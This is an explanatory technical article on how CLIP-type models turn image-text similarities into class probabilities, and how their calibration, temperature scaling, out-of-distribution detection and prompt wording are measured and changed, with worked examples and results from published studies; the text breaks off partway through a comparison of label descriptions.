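# Calibration and out-of-distribution detection in CLIP and similar image-text models

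## How CLIP classifies an image, and how its confidence is judged

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It places images and text in one shared space, so that a photograph lies close to a sentence describing it. Given a list of class names, it can classify images without any training images of those classes. The classifier returns a probability for each name, which people use to decide how far to trust the chosen name and to notice images that none of the names fit. Other groups have since built similar models, such as ALIGN and SigLIP, and "CLIP-type model" below refers to all of them.

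### Two encoders and a matching game

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, networks that each turn their input into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. The image encoder is either a convolutional network or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into small patches. A final linear layer gives both encoders' outputs the same number of entries, 512 in the common version CLIP-B/16. CLIP then rescales every embedding to length one, so multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the products gives the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine similarity is 1 if the embeddings point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

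CLIP's encoders learn from images and their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries. Each training step computed the cosine similarity of every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, a little over a billion similarities in total. Training raised the similarities of the 32,768 true pairs and lowered the rest.

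During training, the model learns to match each image to its own text among the 32,768 in the batch. A softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, turns the image's similarities to the texts into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the right text. The same loss is computed for matching each text to its image, and the two losses are averaged. The method is called "contrastive" because it sets true pairs against false ones. Radford and colleagues point out that each training step is a classification task with 32,768 classes, each defined in words and having one example. This is why the model can later work as a classifier, with class names in place of the captions.

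### From similarities to probabilities

The procedure is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples. The user supplies a finite set of class names, the label list, and puts each name into a prompt template such as "a photo of a dog", since the texts in the pre-training data are usually sentences and seldom single words. The text encoder embeds each of these sentences, the image encoder embeds the image, and the cosine similarities $s_1, \dots, s_K$ between the image and the $K$ sentences go through a softmax. The probability of label $k$ is

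$$p_k = \frac{\exp(100\, s_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(100\, s_j)}$$

The number 100 is the logit scale, a multiplier that CLIP learned in pre-training and that its developers capped at 100. The products $100\,s_k$ are the logits. CLIP predicts the label with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

If the labels are dog, wolf and cat, and an image has cosine similarities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.20 with their sentences, multiplying by 100 gives logits of 27, 25 and 20. Subtracting 27 from each simplifies the arithmetic without changing the softmax.

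| Label | Cosine similarity | Logit | exp(logit − 27) | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.27 | 27 | 1.000 | 88% |
| wolf | 0.25 | 25 | 0.135 | 12% |
| cat | 0.20 | 20 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

A cosine of 0.27 is normal for a correct match, though it looks low. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) ran CLIP with a list of 100 ImageNet classes. For images that belonged to none of the classes, they estimated the second-highest cosine at about 0.23, while a cut-off of about 0.26 on the highest cosine let through 95% of the images that did belong. These values differ by only a few hundredths, and the multiplier turns such small differences into much larger differences in probability. Without it, a softmax on the cosines in the example would give 34%, 34% and 32%.

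The formula depends only on the differences between cosines, so an image with cosines of 0.17, 0.15 and 0.10 would also get an 88% probability for dog, though it matches all three sentences much worse. The probabilities add up to one over whatever list the user wrote, so CLIP always picks a label from that list, even if none fits. Ming and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a tree, which CLIP classifies as a bird when the list contains no trees.

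CLIP's accuracy varies widely between tasks. The best model from Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled images. They also found the model quite weak at classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue and counting objects. The output is a list of percentages in every case, so a user who sees only the percentages cannot tell a strong task from a weak one. We therefore need to know whether the stated confidence matches the chance that the prediction is right when the true label is in the list, and whether the scores give any sign that the true label is missing when it is not.

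### Calibration

The question about listed labels is one of calibration, the agreement between confidence and the share of predictions that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, a classifier is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

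where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label, $y$ the true one and $\hat{p}$ the confidence. No single prediction can confirm or refute this. The 88% for "dog" above is neither right nor wrong by itself; one needs many predictions made at around 88%, and a count of how many were correct.

Because confidence is continuous, few predictions share exactly the same value, so researchers usually group them into bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1.0. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. If the model is calibrated, the bars follow the diagonal; bars below it indicate overconfidence, and bars above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram doesn't show how many predictions each bin contains, so a large gap may involve five images or five thousand. *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (Levine, Pikus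 and colleagues, 2023) therefore includes a histogram of the confidences next to each diagram.

The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins, where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the accuracy within the bin and conf the average confidence within it. Each gap counts in proportion to the number of predictions behind it. Take twenty invented predictions that fall into three bins:

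| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| 0.55 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.040 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.14, or 14%. Over all twenty predictions, the average confidence is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.75. These differ by only 0.06 because the underconfidence in the bottom row cancels part of the overconfidence in the other two. ECE prevents this by taking absolute values. Some papers also report the largest single gap, the maximum calibration error, which is 0.20 here. Both measures vary a lot when samples are small. The row with the largest gap has only four predictions, and if one more of them had been wrong, the gap in that row would have shrunk to 0.05 and the ECE to 0.11.

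Levine and colleagues measured ECE for nine CLIP-type models that differ in architecture and pre-training data, averaging each model's result over three test datasets. The averages ranged from 3.2%, for a large Vision Transformer pre-trained on two billion image-text pairs, to 26.7%, for a ResNet-50 pre-trained on far fewer.

ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable because the papers bin predictions differently. Levine and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, while Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*, used fifteen bins that each hold the same number of predictions. A low ECE also doesn't prove that a classifier is useful. A classifier that is right half the time and always has a confidence of 0.5 has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help separate correct predictions from incorrect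 ones.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

ECE is meant for test sets where every image's true label is in the list. If an image's true label is missing, every possible answer is wrong and any confidence above zero is too high. The task is then to reject the image, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Much of the older literature covers a nearly identical task called open-set recognition.

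The term "out-of-distribution" is misleading for CLIP. For a conventional classifier, "distribution" refers to the training data. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for such classifiers, describes the task as detecting test samples from a distribution other than the training distribution. A conventional classifier's label list is the list of classes it trained on, so an object outside the list is also outside the training classes. With CLIP, an object outside the label list may still have appeared in the training data. The 500,000 search queries used to collect that data included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, so they must have covered nearly all everyday objects.

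*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines out-of-distribution (OOD) detection for CLIP as finding the images that belong to none of the class texts the user supplied. Ming and colleagues use the same definition. An image is in-distribution (ID) if its class is in the label list and OOD if it is not. A photograph of a wolf is ID for the list "dog, wolf, cat" and OOD for the list "dog, cat", even though the pre-training data contains many wolves.

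Some authors use OOD differently. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for recent vision-language models, still defines it against the training distribution. Tu and colleagues apply the term to ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which show ImageNet classes as artworks or drawings. Under the label-list definition, a pencil drawing of a dog is ID as long as "dog" is listed. The change in the image's appearance is called covariate shift, in which the distribution of images $P(x)$ differs while the relation $P(y \mid x)$ between image and label stays the same. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) calls such a change label-preserving, in contrast to semantic shift, where new classes appear.

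What the system should do depends on the type of shift. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a model should make no prediction under semantic shift, whereas researchers use covariate shift mostly to test whether a model still predicts well. A detector that rejects the drawn dog has therefore made a mistake. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) applies this in a stricter test called "full-spectrum" detection, in which the detector must accept ID images in unusual styles and still reject images of unlisted classes.

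OOD images also differ in how hard they are to reject. Near-OOD images closely resemble the listed classes, as the wolf does when the list has only dog and cat. A close-up of a brick wall is far-OOD for the same list because it does not closely resemble either class. *OpenOOD* defines near-OOD sets as differing from the ID data only in their classes, and far-OOD sets as also showing an obvious change of domain.

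Researchers apply these tags to whole datasets, sometimes loosely. Whether an image is near depends on the listed classes, as does whether it is OOD at all. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), for example, marks NINCO and SSB-hard, two image sets chosen for their closeness to ImageNet's classes, as "near" even when the listed classes are EuroSAT's satellite-image categories.

### Scoring a detector

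A detector assigns each image a score and accepts the image as in-distribution (ID) if the score reaches a threshold. The simplest score is the softmax confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) established as the baseline for ordinary classifiers in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The two most common measures of a detector's performance both treat ID images as the positive class by convention.

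AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image, so 50% is chance level and 100% is perfect separation.

- Scores of three ID images: 0.9, 0.8, 0.6. Scores of two OOD images: 0.7, 0.3.
- The ID image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%.

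FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. A lower FPR95 is better.

- Of 100 ID images, 95 score at least 0.40, so the threshold is 0.40.
- Of 200 OOD images, 60 also score at least 0.40, so the FPR95 is 60/200, or 30%.

AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, tested the softmax baseline on a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with crops from Tiny ImageNet as the OOD images. The AUROC was 95.3%, which makes the problem look nearly solved. But the FPR95 was 34.7%, so with the threshold set to keep 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, the detector also accepted more than a third of the OOD images.

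Neither measure depends on how common OOD images are, although this matters a great deal in practice. If 900 of 1,000 images are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 30% accepts 95 ID images and 270 OOD images, so about three quarters of the images it accepts belong to no listed class. For this reason Hendrycks and Gimpel, and many researchers since, also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does change with the proportion of OOD images.

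A confidence score can be poorly calibrated and still detect out-of-distribution inputs well. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, far too high as a probability of being right. But real digits mostly scored even higher, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%. Conversely, a classifier that always gives a confidence of 0.5 can have zero calibration error, but its AUROC is 50%, which is chance level.

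## The logit scale and temperature scaling

In the worked example, the 88% that CLIP gave the label "dog" depends as much on the multiplier of 100 as on the cosines. With a multiplier of 50, the same three cosines would give 72%. One photograph isn't enough to show which figure is better, and CLIP learned the multiplier of 100 on a different task, matching captions to images in very large batches.

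### How CLIP learns the multiplier

CLIP multiplies every cosine similarity in the batch by a multiplier $\exp(t)$, which is always positive. Training adjusts $t$ along with the encoders' weights, so Radford and colleagues did not have to tune the multiplier by hand. Many papers instead use the inverse of the multiplier, a temperature $\tau$ that divides the cosines. Training started at $\tau = 0.07$, a multiplier of about 14.3. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier at 100 ($\tau = 0.01$), which they found necessary to keep training stable.

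CLIP needs a multiplier because cosines cover a narrow range, from −1 to 1. Suppose the encoders were perfect, with a cosine of 1 for the true caption and −1 for each of the other 32,767 captions in the batch. With a multiplier of 1, the softmax would still put only $e^2/(e^2 + 32{,}767)$, or 0.02%, on the true caption. A larger multiplier produces high confidence from smaller differences. If the other captions all have the same cosine, the true caption gets 50% when its cosine exceeds theirs by $\ln(32{,}767)$ divided by the multiplier. That difference is 0.73 at the starting multiplier of 14.3 and 0.10 at 100.

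A larger multiplier lowers the loss for an image whose true caption already has the highest cosine. If a wrong caption has the highest cosine, increasing the multiplier eventually raises the loss, because it concentrates probability on that caption. Below the cap, training moves the multiplier towards a value that balances these two effects, which amounts to calibrating CLIP on the batch-matching task.

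A multiplier that suits this task may not suit a short label list. A lead of 0.10 gives a caption 50% in the batch, but it gives a label more than 99.99% on a list of three. Both percentages could be right, and one multiplier would work for lists of any length, if CLIP's scores perfectly measured how much more likely each text is for this image than for a random one. But the scores are imperfect, and pre-training corrects them only against the other captions in a batch. Most of those are random captions unrelated to the image, whereas a label list often consists of similar classes, such as breeds of dog or models of car. The captions were also written by people, while the labels are class names in a fixed template. Finally, CLIP's multiplier sits exactly at its cap of 100, so the loss would probably have pushed it higher. Its final value therefore reflects a safeguard for training as well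 as any fit between confidence and accuracy.

### Fitting a single temperature

Temperature scaling adjusts the multiplier after pre-training, using labelled images. Guo and colleagues had already used it on conventional classifiers, and it carries over to CLIP without change:

1. Collect some labelled images and compute CLIP's logits for each one, $100\,s_k$ for every label $k$.
2. Choose a candidate temperature $T$ and divide all the logits by it before the softmax.
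3. Take the negative logarithm of the probability on each image's true label, and average over the images. This average is the negative log-likelihood (NLL).
4. Search for the $T$ with the lowest average, and divide the logits of all later images by it.

In symbols, with $n$ labelled images whose true labels are $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp(100\, s_{i,y_i}/T)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(100\, s_{i,k}/T)}$$

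Setting $T = 1$ leaves CLIP unchanged, while a higher $T$ lowers its confidence and a lower $T$ raises it. The logits already include the factor of 100, so dividing them by $T$ is the same as replacing that factor with $100/T$.

Minimising the NLL brings confidence into line with accuracy because the logarithm gives confident mistakes a large loss. Suppose CLIP classifies 100 images using two labels, and the winning logit always leads by 2. Its confidence is then 88% on every image. If only 79 of the predictions are right, the average NLL is 0.547 at $T = 1$. The NLL reaches its minimum of 0.514 near $T = 1.5$, where confidence equals the accuracy of 79%. At $T = 3$, confidence falls too low, to 66%, and the NLL rises to 0.554.

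The dog, wolf and cat example had logits of 27, 25 and 20. Dividing them by $T = 1.5$ gives 18, 16.7 and 13.3, and the probability of "dog" drops from 88% to 79%.

| $T$ | Multiplier ($100/T$) | dog | wolf | cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 200 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 100 | 88% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 67 | 79% | 21% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 20 | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| 100 | 1 | 34% | 34% | 32% |

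"Dog" is the top prediction in every row because dividing all the logits by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest. Temperature scaling therefore doesn't affect CLIP's accuracy. The $T$ that gives calibrated probabilities is not necessarily the best one for detecting images of unlisted classes; a later section covers this.

### Borrowing a temperature from other images

Fitting $T$ requires labelled images, but people often choose zero-shot classification when they have none. Levine and colleagues therefore fitted $T$ on ImageNet, with the template "a photo of" and the class name, and reused it for every other dataset and prompt. They fitted a separate $T$ for each combination of architecture and pre-training data. They tested this on the same nine models and three test datasets as before, where the datasets had between 10 and 397 classes, and compared the result with unscaled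 CLIP and with a $T$ fitted on labelled images of the test task itself.

In the table, LAION-400M and LAION-2B are public collections of 400 million and two billion image-text pairs from the web, and YFCC15M is a set of 15 million pairs from the photo site Flickr.

| Image encoder | Pre-training data | Unscaled | $T$ from ImageNet | $T$ from the test task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-400M | 6.34% | 2.22% | 0.91% |
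| ViT-L-14 | LAION-400M | 6.68% | 1.36% | 0.72% |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-2B | 3.17% | 2.38% | 0.85% |
| ViT-H-14 | LAION-2B | 3.67% | 2.47% | 0.88% |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC15M | 26.69% | 7.60% | 2.61% |

The borrowed temperature lowered the average error of all nine models. It cut the error by about 80% for the ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-400M, but by only a quarter for the same architecture trained on LAION-2B, which had a lower error to begin with. The ResNet-50's error fell from 26.69% to 7.60%, still higher than the unscaled error of any Vision Transformer. A temperature fitted on the test task did better in every case, which shows that the best $T$ is not the same for every dataset. Fitting on the test task is the best a user with labels can do with a single temperature.

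For two of the models, Levine and colleagues plotted ECE against $T$ across several datasets and prompts. Each model's curves reached their minimum at about the same $T$, near 1.55 for one model and near 1.35 for the other. Both values are above 1, so both models were overconfident. Dividing by these temperatures would lower their logit multipliers to about 65 and 74.

Tu and colleagues tested how well a temperature fitted on one set of images works on others. They studied 35 models, including many versions of CLIP, SigLIP and BLIP (a model that also learns to write captions), with pre-training sets of 3 million to 2 billion pairs. They fitted $T$ on half of the ImageNet validation images and tested on the other half, and also on sketches and artworks of ImageNet classes. After scaling, the average ECE of the image-text models dropped to about 5%, while that of classifiers trained on ImageNet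 rose to about 15%. Before scaling, some of the ImageNet classifiers were better calibrated than the image-text models.

The borrowed images need not show the same classes. A $T$ fitted on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, or on photographs from DomainNet, which has 345, still reduced the error on the sketches and artworks considerably. Some error remained, but average confidence now had a correlation above 0.90 with accuracy across the 35 models, so it could at least be used to rank them.

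The labels used to fit $T$ can also be coarser or finer than the test labels. Tu and colleagues used four sets of ImageNet images whose labels form a two-level hierarchy, in which, for example, "backpack" belongs under "bag". They fitted $T$ with the broad labels and tested with the narrow ones, then did the reverse. In both cases the ECE was well below its uncalibrated value and slightly higher than when $T$ was fitted and tested at the same label level.

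A few dozen images are enough to fit the temperature. Averaged over ten random draws, the calibration error stopped falling after 40 to 50 images, when it was close to the error obtained with the whole calibration set. A sample that small leaves out at least 950 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This works because the images only have to determine one number, and every image carries some information about it.

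Tu and colleagues tried artificial images for users who have no labelled photographs. The language model GPT-3 wrote descriptions of each class, and the image generator Stable Diffusion turned them into pictures. With one picture per class, the average ECE on sketches fell from 17% to 7%, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy shrank from 16 percentage points to 6. ECE was still 12% on one of the four label sets, which covers living things. Pictures made from the broad class names worked less well, probably because they differ from the test images in both style and labels.

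This is good evidence that, for image classification, scaling with a rough estimate of $T$ is better than not scaling at all. Tu and colleagues did not test object detection or segmentation, and they warn that their findings may not transfer to such tasks.

### Why earlier work found CLIP well calibrated

In the often cited *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image classifiers and concluded that zero-shot CLIP is well calibrated "given its accuracy". They compared models of similar accuracy and did not claim that CLIP's error was negligible. But their result is still in tension with the finding of Levine and colleagues two years later that CLIP needs a correction.

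Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 51 zero-shot models with 127 ImageNet classifiers. They point out that Minderer and colleagues mainly examined models trained on WIT, OpenAI's own collection of 400 million image-text pairs. Models trained on LAION formed a separate cluster, and those trained on a subset of 80 million LAION pairs were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The nine models that Levine and colleagues studied were open reproductions, none of them trained on WIT, so both groups' conclusions can be true.

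*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), an expanded version with 84 zero-shot models, reports figures for the same architecture trained on different data. The figures below are for ViT-L/14, averaged over ImageNet and six of its variants, with $T$ fitted on ImageNet validation images. MetaCLIP and DFN are curated collections, and CommonPool is a pool of image-text pairs from the web that others select from.

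| Pre-training data | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WIT (OpenAI) | 72% | 6% | 5% |
| LAION-400M | 68% | 17% | 6% |
| LAION-2B | 72% | 11% | 4% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 76% | 9% | 6% |
| DFN-2B | 78% | 7% | 4% |
| CommonPool-XL, unfiltered | 72% | 3% | 4% |
| CommonPool-XL, filtered by a CLIP model | 75% | 8% | 3% |

Before scaling, the errors range from 3% to 17%, and afterwards from 3% to 6%. Most of the difference between training sets therefore came from average overconfidence or underconfidence, which a single temperature can correct. Scaling made almost no difference for OpenAI's model and slightly increased the error of the unfiltered CommonPool model. The two CommonPool rows also show that careful selection of training pairs can raise accuracy while making the unscaled confidence less reliable. Why some training sets lead to more overconfidence than others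 remains unexplained.

The raw probabilities of a CLIP-type model may therefore be less well calibrated than those of OpenAI's version, even when the architecture is identical. Temperature scaling can also work poorly on newer architectures. In another comparison by Tu and colleagues, the later architecture ViTamin-L was the most accurate model, at 79%, but it had an ECE of 21%, which temperature scaling reduced only to 17%.

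*Language as a Label* (2025) classified everyday postures from few images. A single temperature brought the confidences of OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2, a more recent encoder, closer to their accuracy, but it helped less with SigLIP, which is trained with a sigmoid instead of a softmax. This is weak evidence because it comes from one small task, and the SigLIP result conflicts with Tu and colleagues, who found that temperature scaling reduced a large SigLIP model's calibration error from 7% to 4%.

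### Errors that one temperature leaves in place

A single $T$ raises or lowers confidence for all classes together, so it cannot correct errors that go in opposite directions for different classes. Suppose CLIP predicts "dog" for 100 images and "cat" for another 100, always with 80% confidence. If 70 of the dog predictions and 90 of the cat predictions are right, CLIP is overconfident by 10 points on "dog" and underconfident by 10 points on "cat". Overall, 160 of the 200 predictions are right, which matches the 80% confidence. The ECE is therefore zero and temperature scaling has nothing to correct, even though the confidence is misleading for a user who only cares about dogs.

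CLIP does have such class preferences, and they also affect accuracy. In *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models*, Seol, Shin and colleagues (2026) corrected them without labels. They ran CLIP on unlabelled images of the task and added up the probability that each class received, giving uncertain predictions less weight. They then lowered the logits of classes with large shares and raised those of classes with small shares. This step alone lifted the average accuracy of ViT-B/16 over ten datasets from 64.6% to 68.4%. Temperature scaling could not produce this gain because it never changes a prediction. Seol and colleagues report accuracy but not calibration error, so it is unclear how the step affects calibration. The correction would also be a mistake where a class receives many predictions because it really is common, rather than because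 CLIP unduly favours it.

With labelled images, one can fit separate parameters for each class. Tu and colleagues tried this with vector scaling, which gives each class its own adjustment, and with histogram binning, which replaces the confidence in each bin with the accuracy measured there. Both need the label list to stay the same after fitting, so a user who changes the list, as CLIP allows, would have to fit them again. Vector scaling also needs examples of every class, and it took about 5,000 ImageNet images to work well, roughly a hundred times as many as temperature scaling.

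The error also differs by subject matter. The table below gives the ECE of unscaled zero-shot CLIP on some of the eleven datasets in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026).

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech101 (everyday objects) | 94.1% | 1.55% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 91.1% | 1.83% |
| Cars | 75.0% | 3.31% |
| Aircraft | 35.9% | 6.55% |
| DTD (textures) | 60.6% | 6.86% |
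| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 63.8% | 9.12% |
| Average of all eleven | 74.3% | 4.43% |

The average of 4.43% describes few of these cases well. Calibration error is about six times as high on satellite images as on everyday objects. It is only loosely related to accuracy, since CLIP was much worse at recognising aircraft than satellite images but was better calibrated on aircraft.

*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) found the same unevenness, with calibration errors between 2.01% and 14.76% over eleven datasets and an average of 5.38%. On four variants of ImageNet, the ECE was 3.1% or less for three and 21.2% for the fourth, where CLIP classified only 22% of the images correctly. A temperature high enough to correct the fourth would very likely make CLIP underconfident on the others. A $T$ fitted on ordinary ImageNet images does carry over in part to harder ones. Tu and colleagues found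 that it reduced CLIP's calibration error on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a standard network misclassified them, but did not clearly help ImageNet classifiers. In actual use, however, there is no warning when images become harder, so a system with one fixed temperature may be well calibrated one day and badly calibrated the next.

A few dozen labelled images would be enough to fit a separate $T$ for each domain, but this helps only when the user knows which domain an image comes from.

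### How far an ECE can be trusted

Several of the comparisons above depend on differences of one or two percentage points, and ECE is not always accurate enough to support them. Minderer and colleagues describe two opposing biases. Binning lowers ECE because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out, as with the dogs and cats. Having few predictions per bin raises ECE because measured accuracy then differs from confidence by chance. For example, if a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at 50% confidence, its measured accuracy will be off by about 4 points on average, all of which ECE counts as miscalibration. At 95% confidence, the average miss is less than 2 points.

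An accurate model, which makes most of its predictions with confidence near 1, looks better calibrated than a weak one even if both are perfectly calibrated. Using more bins strengthens this effect because each bin holds fewer predictions. Minderer and colleagues found that, in a group of related classifiers, the more accurate models had a higher or lower ECE depending on the number of bins. Their main results use 100 bins, far more than Tu and colleagues or Levine and colleagues used. The four Vision Transformers have values from 0.72% to 0.91% in the last column of the Levine table, and their order probably means little.

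ECE also measures calibration only for the top label. In the example, it uses the 88% for "dog" and leaves out the 12% for "wolf", though the second label might matter a lot to a doctor or a content moderator. Full calibration would require every probability in the output to match how often its label is correct. Minderer and colleagues call testing only the top label slightly weaker but more practical.

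Two other measures, NLL and the Brier score, don't use bins. NLL, which temperature scaling minimises, depends only on the probability given to the true label. The Brier score uses the whole output and is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and a target with 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest. Both also reward accuracy, so a model can score well by being right more often without being better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues subtracted the part of each score that accuracy predicts, and the ranking of model families stayed broadly the same as with ECE.

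Even a reliable difference in calibration can matter less than a difference in accuracy. Minderer and colleagues compared two classifiers in a setting where the system could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. One made 8 percentage points fewer errors, and the other had an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty when the system declined to answer on up to 70% of images. These were conventional classifiers, and different penalties could reverse the result, but when choosing between two CLIP-type models, it is usually better to pick the more accurate one and then fit a temperature for it.

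## How prompt wording and prompt ensembles change confidence

Rewording the labels is another way to change CLIP's confidence without retraining it. Unlike temperature scaling, it can also change which class CLIP predicts.

### Why a template affects confidence

The text encoder reads the whole sentence, so a new template moves the embeddings of all the classes. If the move raised every cosine by the same amount, the probabilities would stay the same, since the softmax depends only on differences. In practice the embeddings move unevenly and the gaps between cosines change. For an image embedding $x$ and the text embeddings $t_j$ and $t_k$ of two labels, the gap is

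$$s_j - s_k = x \cdot (t_j - t_k), \qquad |s_j - s_k| \le \lVert t_j - t_k \rVert$$

The inequality holds because $x$ has length one. A template that packs the text embeddings closely together therefore limits how large the gaps can be. Shrinking every gap to 80% of its size would have the same effect as raising $T$ from 1 to 1.25, and would lower the probability of "dog" in the earlier example from 88% to 83%. When a template shrinks some gaps more than others, the order of the labels can also change.

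In *C-TPT*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) ran CLIP with 80 hand-written templates and found clearly different calibration errors among templates of similar accuracy. For each template, they measured the spread of the class embeddings, meaning their average distance from their centre. Among templates whose accuracy was within 3% of the best on a dataset, a wider spread went with a lower ECE. The correlation averaged −0.76 for ViT-B/16 and −0.70 for ResNet-50, so spread accounts for roughly half of the variation in ECE. For example, "This is a photo of" gave a wider spread and better calibration than "the nearest shape in this image is".

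Yoon and colleagues suspect that descriptive templates leave the class name with less influence on the embedding. The inequality above suggests that this could make confidence too low for the accuracy. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Yoon and colleagues also found tightly clustered text embeddings after test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the prompt to each image, and there CLIP was overconfident. Spread is still a convenient way to compare templates of similar accuracy, because computing it takes only the label list.

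Calibration varies moderately across ordinary prompt templates. On variants of ImageNet, *Bridging the Confidence Gap* reports zero-shot ECEs from 4.19% to 6.50% across seven templates.

### Ambiguous names, bare names and long descriptions

Some errors come from ambiguous class names. ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine. If both labels read "a photo of a crane", their embeddings are identical, so they get equal probabilities and neither can exceed 50%, however clear the photo is. "Boxer" can mean a dog or an athlete, and *Enhancing Image Retrieval* (2024) shows the usual remedy of adding the category, as in "a boxer, a type of dog".

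Ge, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models*, looked for such errors among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. With bare class names, ViT-B/16 put the right label first for 64.2% of images and among its top five for 89.4%. They traced many of the near misses to uneven naming:

- CLIP assigned 96% of the images labelled "tusker" to other elephant classes, such as "Asian elephant", whose names include the word "elephant".
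- It classified most images labelled "balloon" as "airship". Using the more specific name "hot-air balloon" often fixed this.
- It classified 91% of the images labelled "screw" as "metal nail", apparently because only the second name mentions metal.

They also found that "fig", the fruit, had the highest average cosine of all 1,000 classes. They suggest that captions often use "fig." as an abbreviation for "figure", so the word matches many kinds of picture. The high cosine of such a label lowers the probabilities of the other classes on unrelated images, and no temperature removes that advantage.

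Putting a class name in a template usually gives higher accuracy than using the bare name. *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP* (2025) reports average accuracy over eleven datasets of 62.12% with bare names and 64.00% with templates. It also finds that accuracy on an image depends partly on how well the image matches the template, separately from how well it matches the class. *DEFTS* (2026) also tests a classifier that uses the text embeddings only to define a subspace. The classifier projects the images into that subspace, averages the projected images of each class, and assigns each test image to the nearest average. Better templates raised zero-shot accuracy but made little difference to this classifier. This suggests that a good template mainly moves each label's embedding closer to its own images, while the subspace separates the classes about equally well with better or worse templates.

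An unsuitable template can do far more damage. *Hyper3-CLIP* (2026), a CLIP variant that places its embeddings in a curved space, averaged only 3.26% accuracy on datasets of dishes, birds and flowers with their inherited templates, such as "food :" followed by the name of the dish, but 42.11% with ordinary photo templates. This is an extreme case from an unusual model, but the other models in the comparison also did better on average with the photo templates.

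More detail in the label doesn't reliably raise confidence. Damirchi, Rodríguez-Opazo and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot Retrieval*, compared the confidence of CLIP-B/16 under six kinds of text:

- the bare class name
- the name plus a general category, such as "a type of pet"
- a description written by GPT-3
- a definition from the lexical database WordNet
- a definition from Wiktionary
- the last three words on the path to the class in WordNet's hierarchy

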